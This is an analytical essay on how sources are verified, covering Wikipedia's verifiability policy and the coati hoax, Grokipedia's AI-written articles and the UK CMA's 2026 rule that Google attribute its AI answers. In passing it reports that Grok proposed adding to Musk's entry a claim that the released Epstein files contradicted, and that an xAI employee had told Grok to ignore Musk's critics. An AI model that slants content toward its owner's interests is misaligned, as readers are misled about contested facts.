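The policy used to include the line "the threshold for inclusion is verifiability, not truth". This let volunteers, many of them not experts, avoid having to decide what was true. Editors can't replace published sources with personal knowledge, even if they feel sure the sources are wrong, but they can report what a medical trial found without being able to judge the trial themselves. When reliable sources disagree, editors should describe each view, say who holds it and give more space to the more prominent ones. Publishers therefore have much of the authority, but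 editors still decide which publishers are reliable and which views are prominent.

### A false name for the coati

In July 2008 Dylan Breves, a student from New York, edited the article on the coati, a relative of the raccoon, to say that it was also known as the Brazilian aardvark. Breves had made the name up and gave no source, as Eric Randall reported in the New Yorker in 2014. Another editor who doubted the name could have dealt with it like this:

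1. The editor marks the sentence "citation needed", or deletes it and gives a reason in the short note that accompanies each edit.
2. Anyone who wants to restore the sentence has to add an inline citation to a source that directly supports it. According to Wikipedia's page on verifiability challenges, this applies even if they believe the person who removed it is wrong.
3. If they do cite something, the doubter needs a specific objection, such as that the source never mentions the name. The two sides can argue on the article's talk page, which anyone can read.
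4. Either side can open the article's history and compare two versions. The software highlights the words that changed and shows which account changed them and when. Here it would show the name arriving without a source.
5. An editor restores the earlier wording. The reversal becomes another entry in the history, so other people can see it and dispute it.

The name stayed for years and spread to other websites, two British newspapers and a book from a university press. By 2014 Wikipedia's article cited a 2010 Telegraph story as evidence for the name. This is circular citation, in which Wikipedia relies on a source that probably took the claim from Wikipedia. The policy bans citing Wikipedia or sites that copy it, but newspapers rarely say where they found an animal's nickname. The public history helped expose the mistake because it showed when Breves made the edit, and a search found no earlier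 use of the name.

The record is less decisive when both sides have good sources. In November 2025 the article "Gaza genocide" began by defining its subject as "the ongoing, intentional and systematic destruction of the Palestinian people" in Gaza. *A Wikipedia Of Alternative Facts?* (Wilmot, 2026) describes how Wikipedia's co-founder, Jimmy Wales, objected on the talk page. Wales wanted the article to say that some governments, legal bodies and other organisations had applied the term and others had rejected it. One editor replied, "Show your homework and argue your position," and added that Wales was "just an editor".

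Even under the policy, these editors had to decide whether the sources justified stating the claim as fact or only reporting that some people made it, which is close to deciding whether it is true. But Wales had no special power to impose a wording. Readers could also see who had argued for each wording and why, whereas Google's label for Jerusalem came with no such record.

### How well the citations hold up

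*Multilingual Reference Need Assessment System for Wikipedia* (2026) describes the verifiability policy as "frequently unmet" and presents software that flags sentences that need a reference. Even when a claim has a reference, the source may not support it. Walden, Ricci and colleagues (2025), in *How Grounded is Wikipedia?*, used a language model to compare claims in English Wikipedia biographies with the web pages cited for them. The pages did not support 26.5% of the claims. Introductions often have no citations because they are meant to summarise the rest of the article, but the rest of the article did not support 19.3% of the claims in them. Many of these unsupported claims were dates and places of birth or death.

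It is unfair to Wikipedia to compare this result with the seemingly better rate of 11.0% unsupported claims that Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery found in AI Overviews. They checked each claim against every readable page the summary cited, whereas Walden and colleagues used only the sources cited for each sentence. Walden and colleagues also couldn't read printed books or paywalled articles, which many biographies rely on. However, they left out sentences with no citation, and suspected that including those that need one would make the result worse.

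The Pew Research Center estimated in 2024 that 11% of the references linked from English Wikipedia were inaccessible. Editors can often repair a dead link by pointing it to a saved copy in the Wayback Machine, though this will get harder as more publishers block the archive.

Few readers would notice a dead link, because they rarely click on references. In *Quantifying Engagement with Citations on Wikipedia*, Piccardi, Redi and colleagues (2020) recorded what readers of English Wikipedia did over four weeks in spring 2019. Readers clicked on a reference in 0.29% of page views (0.56% on computers and 0.13% on phones). Of the 24 million web addresses that articles cited, 93% received no clicks. The Internet Archive received 882,000 clicks, more than any other site.

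Wikipedia's readers therefore seem to follow references even less often than users of AI Overviews do. Because Wikipedia is so popular, they still clicked on references over 14 million times in a month, according to *Navigating Knowledge* (2025).

Piccardi and colleagues concluded that people mostly follow references when the article doesn't contain what they want to know, so many of those clicks weren't attempts to check a claim. Readers clicked on references in 0.68% of views of short articles, compared with 0.27% for long ones, and clicked less as an article grew. References about births, deaths and marriages were especially popular, which suggests curiosity more than doubt.

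### Whether a few checkers protect everyone

Wikipedia's defenders can reply that most readers don't need to check, because one person who finds a mistake can correct it for everyone who reads the article later.

A rough calculation shows how far this works. Suppose one in 100 clicks on a reference leads somebody to find and fix a particular false claim. This figure is only a guess, but it gives a chance per page view of

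p = 0.0029 × 0.01 = 0.000029

After n views, the chance that somebody has fixed the claim is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Views per month | Chance of a fix within a year | Average wait for a fix |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 10% | Almost 10 years |
| 3,000 | 65% | About a year |
| 30,000 | Over 99.9% | Just over a month |

Readers alone would correct few mistakes in obscure articles. About 83% of the articles opened during the study had fewer than 300 views in the four weeks. Popular articles get corrected much sooner, but in every row an average of about 34,000 views (1/p) pass before the fix. A few checkers protect later readers, but not those who have already seen the mistake.

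The calculation leaves out the people who probably check most, because Piccardi and colleagues wanted to measure ordinary readers and excluded anyone who had edited Wikipedia during the study. Editors can follow articles and see each change soon after it is made, so they can catch crude vandalism without waiting for a reader to notice it. Plausible inventions are harder to catch. The coati's nickname and the unsourced figure for Hillary Clinton's height that Google copied both lasted for years.

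Readers who never click a citation also benefit, because an editor who expects a challenge has a reason to find a good source before writing. Companies that reuse Wikipedia's articles, including Google, get this checking for free.

### What the policy costs

If all the reliable sources repeat a mistake, someone who knows better must get the correction published before Wikipedia can use it. Editors also can't write an article about a subject that independent sources have ignored. Documents in public archives and inscriptions on tombstones count as published, but knowledge passed on only by word of mouth does not. Wilmot mentions an effort to fill gaps in Wikipedia's coverage of women, which is harder when earlier publishers also neglected women.

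A search engine with the same rule would lose useful answers as well. Somebody with a broken washing machine may get the best advice from a forum post about a fault that no manufacturer or magazine has described.

The policy also turns arguments about facts into arguments about sources. Larry Sanger helped write Wikipedia's core policies before leaving in 2002, and The Signpost reported his return in September 2025 with "Nine Theses" for reform. DiResta writes in *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities* that Sanger wants to abolish "source blacklists" and thinks editors accept CNN but avoid The Epoch Times because of political bias. Several Republicans in Congress have also attacked the source rules and demanded the names of volunteers who settle disputes.

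DiResta sees this as a struggle over what search engines and chatbots will present as true, since they draw on Wikipedia. Sanger is right that rating sources can't be entirely neutral, but that doesn't make the current ratings wrong. Someone has to decide whether an outlet checks its facts, and unlike Google, Wikipedia's volunteers do so on a public noticeboard.

Sanger has also proposed parallel articles that openly take different sides. These could prevent some disputes, but readers might choose the article that matches what they already believe. Google's snippets similarly gave people the answer that their question about reptiles implied.

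### Grokipedia's version

Elon Musk, who calls Wikipedia "Wokipedia", launched an alternative called Grokipedia on 27 October 2025. xAI's Grok writes the articles, though many began as copies of Wikipedia's. Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025) found in *What did Elon change?* that articles carrying Wikipedia's open licence were on average 90% similar to the originals.

Grokipedia cites about twice as many sources as Wikipedia, but a smaller share of them are reliable. According to figures that DiResta quotes from Mantzarlis, 85.3% of Grokipedia's articles on controversial subjects cited at least one source that Wikipedia's editors consider generally unreliable, compared with 53% on Wikipedia. Longer lists of sources are more likely to include a bad one, and Musk would dispute the editors' ratings. But almost 22% of these Grokipedia articles used sources that Wikipedia has blacklisted, compared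 with 2.0% on Wikipedia, and doubling the number of citations wouldn't explain a gap that large.

Readers can't edit Grokipedia. They suggest a correction, Grok accepts or rejects it, and a public log shows the decision. Decisions were often quick, with a median of about three minutes in the early months, but DiResta waited about two weeks for Grokipedia to remove false claims from her entry. One of them, that her team had censored 22 million tweets, had also appeared in written testimony in the Congressional record, an official source that can make a false claim look well sourced without confirming it.

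Grok also proposes changes, and by about January 2026 it was proposing more than people were. Columbia Journalism Review reported that on 31 January Grok suggested adding to Musk's entry that he had never been mentioned in the files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. A batch of the files released the day before had mentioned him several times.

DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April*, examined 34,519 articles and found no decisions on suggested edits after about 24 April. By August, 13,002 suggestions were waiting, including requests to add that SpaceX had sold shares to the public in June. To check whether Grok was still changing articles without logging it, they compared about 480 archived pages from before and after the stoppage and found no changes to the text. xAI hadn't announced the halt, and readers had no obvious sign that articles were out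 of date.

The log was unreliable too. After xAI apparently rewrote much of the site in March, the log began to show many accepted suggestions as rejected, because the software could no longer find the passages they referred to. It now listed nine of the ten launch-week edits to the article on the actress Prunella Scales as rejected, although the article seemed to include them.

Grokipedia also had a few people doing much of the checking. Thirteen users made 42.6% of the suggestions that came from people, and one of them sent in over 8,000. They couldn't change the text themselves, so their work couldn't protect readers once xAI's system stopped responding.

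Adair (2026) reports in *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes* that Grokipedia's updates resumed in late September. Grokipedia still shows readers' requests and whether it approved them, but reveals less than Wikipedia about who changed what. Adair, who founded the fact-checking site PolitiFact, found 32 errors in Grokipedia's biography of him, which was labelled "fact-checked by Grok", and none in Wikipedia's. This is only one biography, but Adair is unusually well placed to check it. He also thought that Wikipedia's article lacked criticism of his work and that Grokipedia was good at finding obscure details.

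Grokipedia's mistakes can reach people who never visit it. DiResta and Robertson cite a March 2026 analysis that found about 356,000 citations to Grokipedia in AI answers, compared with about 25 million to Wikipedia. An answer that cites both may seem to have two independent sources when one copied the other.

### What search engines could borrow

Several of Wikipedia's rules would work for answers that a model writes new for each query. Google could cite a source beside each claim and leave out any claim the source doesn't support, just as Wikipedia's editors may delete a challenged sentence that nobody can source. It could say who holds each view on a disputed question. It could also mark doubtful statements, as Wikipedia does with "citation needed", and Li and Aral's experiment suggests that readers would heed the marks. Google could publish its ratings of sources and let people challenge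 them in public, because each rating affects many answers.

People can compare versions, reverse an edit or argue over a sentence only if the text lasts, and Google's summaries don't last. Correcting one answer does nothing for the next reader unless Google finds a cause that affects other answers too. The mistake in the calculation above could go on misleading people long after the 34,000th view.

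Google could partly solve this problem by storing one answer to each common question whose answer rarely changes, such as what a normal liver test looks like. Doctors could correct it for everyone, and a public history could show their changes. But a single fixed answer would give Google's wording even more authority, so readers would also need somewhere to dispute it. Stored answers wouldn't suit breaking news or unusual personal questions. For those, the nearest equivalent to Wikipedia's history would be a public log of the model's instructions and source ratings.

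## The UK rule that Google must attribute its AI answers

On 3 June 2026 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's competition regulator, ordered Google to take reasonable steps to attribute the web pages that its AI answers use. The order took effect on 3 December. Google had argued that the rule was unnecessary, while publishers wanted a stricter one. The CMA summarises both sides and gives its reasons in its final decision, *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), which therefore covers many of the arguments about whether the law should require provenance.

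### What Google has to do

When an AI feature in Google Search uses a publisher's content, paragraph 8 of the CMA's *Publisher CR Notice* requires Google to take reasonable steps to attribute the content clearly and accurately and give users "a clear means to access" it. Google can balance this against "broader end-user experience, design aesthetics and source diversity". It must also publish an explanation of how it attributes content and how it ensures and measures the factual accuracy of its answers.

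Because Google only has to take reasonable steps, a single wrong link wouldn't necessarily break the rule. The CMA's *Interpretative Notes in relation to the Publisher Conduct Requirement* accept that AI answers can't always be completely accurate. The fault that removed links from some AI Overviews in February 2026 might not have broken the rule either, if Google had fixed it promptly. The CMA would have expected Google's compliance officer to report it as soon as practicable, but paragraph 8 would not have required Google to tell its users.

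The rule defines a publisher as anyone who makes content available on the web, so a blogger has the same rights as the BBC. Publishers can also keep their pages out of Google's AI answers and out of future training of its models, and Google mustn't rank them lower for doing so. Since 3 December Google has had to offer this choice for whole directories of a website, and it has until 3 March 2027 to offer it for single pages. The rule runs until 10 October 2030 unless the CMA changes or revokes it.

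### Why a competition regulator made the rule

The CMA can impose such requirements only on a company with "strategic market status". It gave Google that status in general search in October 2025. Under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, each requirement must pursue at least one of three objectives and be one of a fixed list of types. For the attribution requirement, the CMA relied on the objectives of fair dealing and of trust and transparency. It also relied on its power to make Google give publishers clear and accurate information, including about how Google uses and attributes their content.

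The legal basis therefore has more to do with publishers than with readers. The CMA expects readers to benefit too, because attribution should help them check whether an answer is true. But it mainly considered what publishers need to know before deciding whether to let Google use their pages. KGI (2026), a research institute at Georgetown University, supported the rule on similar grounds. It doubted that the CMA's proposals would bring new competitors into search, and saw the publisher rule as a way to address how Google's market power affects publishers.

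Publishers want a link to credit them whenever Google uses their work, while readers want it to provide evidence for the claim, even if that evidence comes from a page the model never used. If an AI Overview takes its advice from one hospital and links to another that says the same thing, the uncredited hospital has a reasonable complaint, but the reader has lost very little.

### Google's objections

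Google told the CMA that it already had an incentive to attribute content, and would have a stronger one once publishers could withdraw their pages. This is partly right, since Google was linking to sources before the order. But the linked pages didn't always support the claims in its AI answers, and readers who seldom open them put little pressure on Google to fix this.

Publishers' threat to withdraw may also be weak. Some respondents told the CMA that AI Overviews are so prominent that publishers may feel unable to leave them. A large newspaper group might get Google's attention by withdrawing, but a gardening blog probably wouldn't. The CMA decided that a duty was necessary because of Google's scale and because its AI features are changing.

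Google also warned that the rule could make search worse for users and reduce clicks to publishers. The CMA's summary of this argument includes no figures. Ding and colleagues' experiment gives a little evidence against it, since more people hovered over a citation when an answer had five citations than when it had one. Still, too many links can make an answer hard to read, which is partly why the CMA left the design to Google.

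Google had a stronger objection to the CMA's draft notes, which referred to content that made a "significant contribution" to an answer. Google said this contribution was inherently difficult to determine. Suppose an AI Overview says that acetaminophen is usually safe in pregnancy, and the model was given two hospital pages that said so. One way to measure a page's contribution is to remove it and see whether the answer changes. Removing either page alone would change nothing, because the other would still support the answer, so this test would credit neither.

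A fairer method, which game theorists call the Shapley value, averages what each page adds to every combination of the other pages. It would give each hospital half the credit if the model wouldn't have written the sentence without them. With eight pages, the median number that AI Overviews cite, there are 2⁸ = 256 combinations, and Google would have to generate at least one answer for each. With 24 pages there would be almost 17 million. The model might have learned the fact in training and written the same sentence with no pages, and then neither hospital would get any credit.

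The CMA dropped the phrase, citing its ambiguity and the technical difficulty. This was sensible, but the objection doesn't count against attribution in general. Google can check whether a page supports a sentence without knowing what caused the sentence, as Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery did in their audit of AI Overviews.

Google also feared that it might have to show dozens of irrelevant or unreliable sources, which would damage users' trust and publishers' reputations. That could have happened under the contribution test, since query fan-out can bring in many pages that each affect an answer slightly. It is much less likely under a rule that requires only clear and accurate attribution, because most sentences need only one or two good sources. Google could also put the rest in a list that users can open.

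### Accuracy figures

The CMA's draft would have required Google to report measures of how factual its answers were. Google objected that this would reveal sensitive information to competitors. It also said that publishers couldn't act on the figures, which would be useful only to people trying to manipulate its systems.

The CMA removed the measures from its notes for three reasons:

- AI answers involve chance and can't always be completely accurate.
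- If only Google published figures, people couldn't compare it with other services, and it might lose business unfairly.
- The CMA had seen no evidence that Google's answers were less factual than those of comparable services.

The worry about comparison is reasonable. If Google admitted that 5% of its claims lacked support and its competitors published nothing, some people would switch to a service that was no better. But this is an argument for requiring figures from every large AI search company, which the CMA couldn't do with an order that applies only to Google. Its point about comparable services also doesn't help someone who needs to know how often Google's health answers are wrong, even if every other company's answers are wrong just as often.

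Google's point about manipulation applies only to some disclosures. A swindler trying to get false pages into AI Overviews, as the FBI accuses an Oregon man of doing, would benefit from knowing exactly how Google filters its sources, but would learn almost nothing from an overall error rate. Google already assesses the factuality of AI Overviews when it reviews their quality, so it presumably has figures it could publish.

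Google still has to describe the steps it takes to ensure and measure accuracy, and how it deals with mistakes. It can withhold commercial information whose disclosure might significantly harm its legitimate business interests, but it must tell the CMA what it has left out and why. The CMA won't accept as a reason that a disclosure might persuade publishers to withdraw their pages.

### What publishers wanted

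The BBC, the Financial Times and Guardian Media Group were among many respondents who wanted the CMA to explain more fully what counted as sufficient attribution. Some proposed requiring prominent links, and others wanted a minimum standard. The CMA replaced "sufficient" with the current wording about clarity, accuracy and access, but refused to prescribe a design. It said people could reasonably disagree about the best approach, and that detailed rules might harm users or hold back innovation.

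A fixed design could have become outdated. A rule from 2014 about the link under a featured snippet would have been little help with an AI Overview that combines eight pages. But the rule's wording is loose enough that Google could probably comply with small icons that few people notice. The CMA could have required a result without dictating the layout, for example that most users in a test can find the source of a given sentence within ten seconds.

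Publishers were more successful in getting explanations. The Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, wanted Google to explain how it selects sources and how it monitors the accuracy of its attributions. The CMA now expects Google to publish information on both.

Impress, a British press regulator, and Guardian Media Group also wanted a complaints process that would let publishers request corrections when Google wrongly attributed something to them. The CMA refused because Google's index contains several billion websites and a significant share of them might complain. It noted that Google already collects feedback through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, but admitted that publishers can't see the results. Publishers who remain unhappy can withdraw the affected pages.

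This is the least convincing part of the decision. Google already handles copyright complaints about billions of web addresses, so the number of websites isn't a good enough reason on its own. Withdrawal is also a poor substitute for a correction. If an AI Overview links to a charity's page but gets the dose of a drug wrong, and the charity withdraws the page, patients lose a correct source and Google may give the same wrong dose with a link to someone else. Until March 2027, the charity might have to withdraw a whole directory to remove one page. Google told the CMA that page-level withdrawals might not fix systematic problems.

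A better reason for refusing would have been that a complaint is hard to judge once the answer has changed. By the time somebody investigates, the mistake may have disappeared for that search but not for others. Publishers would need a saved copy of the answer, and Google would need to look for the cause of the mistake. To keep the number of complaints manageable, Google could limit a formal process to mistakes that risk serious harm, such as wrong medical advice.

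Two weeks later, the CMA's *Fair ranking CR notice* did require Google to offer a formal process for settling disputes with a narrower group, the publishers it has manually excluded from its search index. There are presumably far fewer of them, and each dispute concerns a decision that Google can look up.

### Sentences with no source page

The case didn't settle whether Google must attribute text that a model produces from its training. The CMA's definition of an AI feature includes the model behind it, so one could argue that Google has to attribute the web pages the model was trained on as well as those it retrieved. But training leaves no record of which page led to which sentence, and reasonable steps can hardly include something nobody knows how to do.

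A stricter law could ban such sentences, but this would also remove useful ones. If a page gives the price of a drug in dollars and the model converts it to pounds, the result might not appear on any page. This will happen more often as models work out more for themselves. It makes more sense for the search engine to show the page with the original price, the exchange rate and the calculation. When there is no source or calculation to show, it could label the sentence as unsourced.

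According to *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews* (Schwartz, 2026), Google says the model writes its response from search results and then links to pages that support it, a step Google calls "corroboration". These links give readers something to check, but they don't establish provenance, because the model may have got the claim elsewhere. They can also make a claim look better supported than it is. For example, if the model learned a false nickname for the coati from Wikipedia, Google could easily find a newspaper that had copied it.

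### Links that reassure too much

Another objection is that a legal duty to cite sources might increase trust without improving accuracy, since experiments suggest that people trust answers with links more even when a link is broken or irrelevant. A law that required only links would make this worse, because companies could comply by linking every sentence to a vaguely related page.

The UK rule also requires accuracy, which could make links more informative. If the cited pages support 89 of 100 claims and Google links all 100, the links don't help readers tell which 11 to doubt. But if Google checked each claim and removed the links from nine of those 11, and from four supported claims by mistake, 85 of the 87 claims still linked (98%) would have support. Nine of the 13 claims without links (69%) would lack it. A reader who trusted linked claims and doubted the others would usually be right,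 without opening the cited pages.

Google would need an incentive to leave those 13 claims unlinked, or to delete them. If the CMA treats a missing link as a failure and rarely checks whether links are accurate, Google's safest choice is to link every claim.

### Help for established publishers

A duty to attribute accurately could also push Google towards famous sources. To avoid penalties, it may prefer a national newspaper to a patients' forum, even if the forum has the better answer. Large publishers also have more staff to monitor how Google credits them and more power to negotiate. The CMA lets Google make agreements with publishers about their use of the opt-out, and a major newspaper is more likely to get such an agreement than a small charity.

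To limit this, the rule includes source diversity among the things Google's attribution should reflect. The rule also helps small publishers in one respect, because a little-known expert whose page Google uses can't become known to readers without credit. On balance, the UK's duty to credit the pages Google uses is probably good for small publishers. A duty to use only approved sources would be bad for them, but the UK has not imposed one.

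### Europe and the United States

EU law doesn't clearly require a search engine to show the sources of each AI answer. The Digital Markets Act requires the largest search engines to rank results fairly. The CMA's approach goes further than that act, according to Ronan Scanlan of the law firm Steptoe, who is cited in Newstex's *What the CMA's new Google rules mean for content licensing*. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, but that summary can't show where a particular sentence in an answer came from. The CMA noted that by June 2026 the European Commission was investigating whether Google's use of online content for AI was anticompetitive.

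In the United States, a similar rule would probably face a challenge under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people and companies say things as well as to silence them. In 2014 a federal judge in New York ruled that the amendment protected the Chinese search company Baidu when it left pro-democracy material out of its results. In 2024 an appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report on how they moderated hate speech and misinformation. Google could argue that its choice of which sources to show is also an editorial judgement.

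Supporters of a provenance rule could point to the Supreme Court's 1985 decision in *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel*. It allows the government to require factual, uncontroversial disclosures in advertising if they are reasonably related to preventing deception and aren't too burdensome. A US law would be safer if it required search engines to disclose only which pages the model retrieved, which is a matter of fact, because the reliability or diversity of those pages is partly a matter of opinion. But search answers aren't advertisements, so a court might apply a stricter test.

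The Munich court's view that AI Overviews are Google's own words makes the company liable in Germany, but it could help Google in an American court. Google could argue that nobody may force it to cite sources for its own speech, just as nobody may force a newspaper to name its sources. Newspapers often have confidential sources to protect, though, while Google is using public web pages, which weakens the comparison. Courts also haven't settled whether a model's output counts as speech. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to rule that it does.

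### Answers the rule leaves out

The attribution duty covers publishers' content that Google has collected by crawling the web for its search engine, when that content is used in AI features of Google Search and shown to people in the UK. Many direct answers don't meet all these conditions:

| Answer | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An AI Overview shown in Leeds that uses a US hospital's page | Yes | The reader is in the UK, and the publisher can be anywhere |
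| The same AI Overview shown in Chicago | No | The reader is outside the UK |
| An AI Overview written only from data that Google licenses | No | Google didn't get the data by crawling the web |
| The label for Jerusalem in a knowledge panel | Probably not | The label comes from a database, not from generative AI |
| An answer in Google's Gemini app | No | The app is separate from Google Search, though publishers can withhold their pages from it |
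| An answer from ChatGPT, Perplexity or Grok | No | The order applies only to Google |

Google complained that parts of the proposal could "place Google under heavier restrictions than its close AI rivals". It has a point on attribution, because the CMA has put the duty on Google even though ChatGPT omits sources more often than AI Overviews do. But Google has by far the larger share of search, so its mistakes reach more people. A company with strong competitors also has more to lose if users dislike its answers.

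Knowledge panels are a more surprising gap, because missing sources are common there and Google has the weakest technical excuse for them.

### Notice when answers change

The publisher rule doesn't require Google to tell anyone that an answer has changed. The CMA's *Google search fair ranking conduct requirement* (2026), imposed on 17 June 2026, does require sufficient notice, because businesses had told the CMA that Google made changes without giving enough. Google must also rank unpaid results by objective and non-discriminatory criteria, including in AI features, and be open about how it ranks them.

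Google has since published its policy, which covers when websites will get advance notice, how they can give feedback and how to use a new appeal route in the UK (Southern, 2026, *Google Documents Advance Notice For Significant Ranking Updates*).

This requirement helps website owners prepare for a change in ranking, but it would do little for someone who had read one of Google's summaries about liver tests. Google didn't have to change the order of the ordinary results when it withdrew those summaries, and it wouldn't have to if it gave a new instruction to use more confident wording, so both kinds of change seem to fall outside the requirement. An instruction to ignore Google's critics, like the one an xAI employee gave Grok about Musk's critics, might break the rule on objective criteria if it affected which pages appeared in an AI Overview, but outsiders would first have to discover the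 instruction.

Google announced a new model for search, Gemini 4 Hydrogen, a couple of days after it began a major ranking update in November 2026. Schwartz objected that such closely integrated systems probably shouldn't have overlapping updates. Even though both changes were announced, anyone tracking Google's answers that week would have struggled to tell which one had changed them.

### Google's compliance so far

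Google began to comply before the deadline. Stan (2026), in *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers*, reported in June that Google would offer the new publisher controls worldwide. *The publisher conduct requirement*, the CMA's short guide for publishers, confirmed that Google was already introducing parts of them.

The rule also requires Google to give publishers data on how people use their pages in AI answers, but Google was slower to do this. On 2 November, a month before the deadline, it said it had nothing to announce about adding more of this data to Search Console, its reporting tool for website owners (Southern, 2026, *Google Says No AI Click Reporting News Yet, Ahead Of UK Deadline*).

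On 24 November, *Google Search Ranking Hub, New Ranking Principles, Feedback & AI Training Control* (Schwartz, 2026) described a new site collecting Google's explanations of ranking, its notice periods and its feedback forms. One of the documents, Google's *Attribution and Factuality in Search Generative AI Features*, covers how Google chooses links, how it checks answers and what publishers can do if it misattributes their content. These are the main subjects that the CMA asked for in its notes.

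According to the document, the model bases an AI Overview on snippets from the ranked pages, which could explain how an answer omits a condition that appears elsewhere on the page. Google chooses which links to display by balancing relevance and quality against a clear layout and a diverse set of sources, so readers may be seeing a selection made partly for appearance. The links may appear as small icons within the text, groups of source cards, or rows that the reader has to expand.

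Google must send the CMA a compliance report every six months for the first year, then once a year if the CMA is generally satisfied. The CMA expects Google to publish a summary or a version without confidential details. Several publishers wanted an independent audit at the start. The CMA decided that Google's own plan and reports would be enough, but it can order an outside report later.

The CMA says it may judge whether the attribution duty is working by how often AI answers include links, how many they include, or whether users trust the answers. These would be poor measures, because AI Overviews already had plenty of links before the rule and bad links can also raise trust. The CMA would learn more if each year it collected a few thousand AI Overviews shown to people in the UK and checked whether the linked pages support the claims in them.
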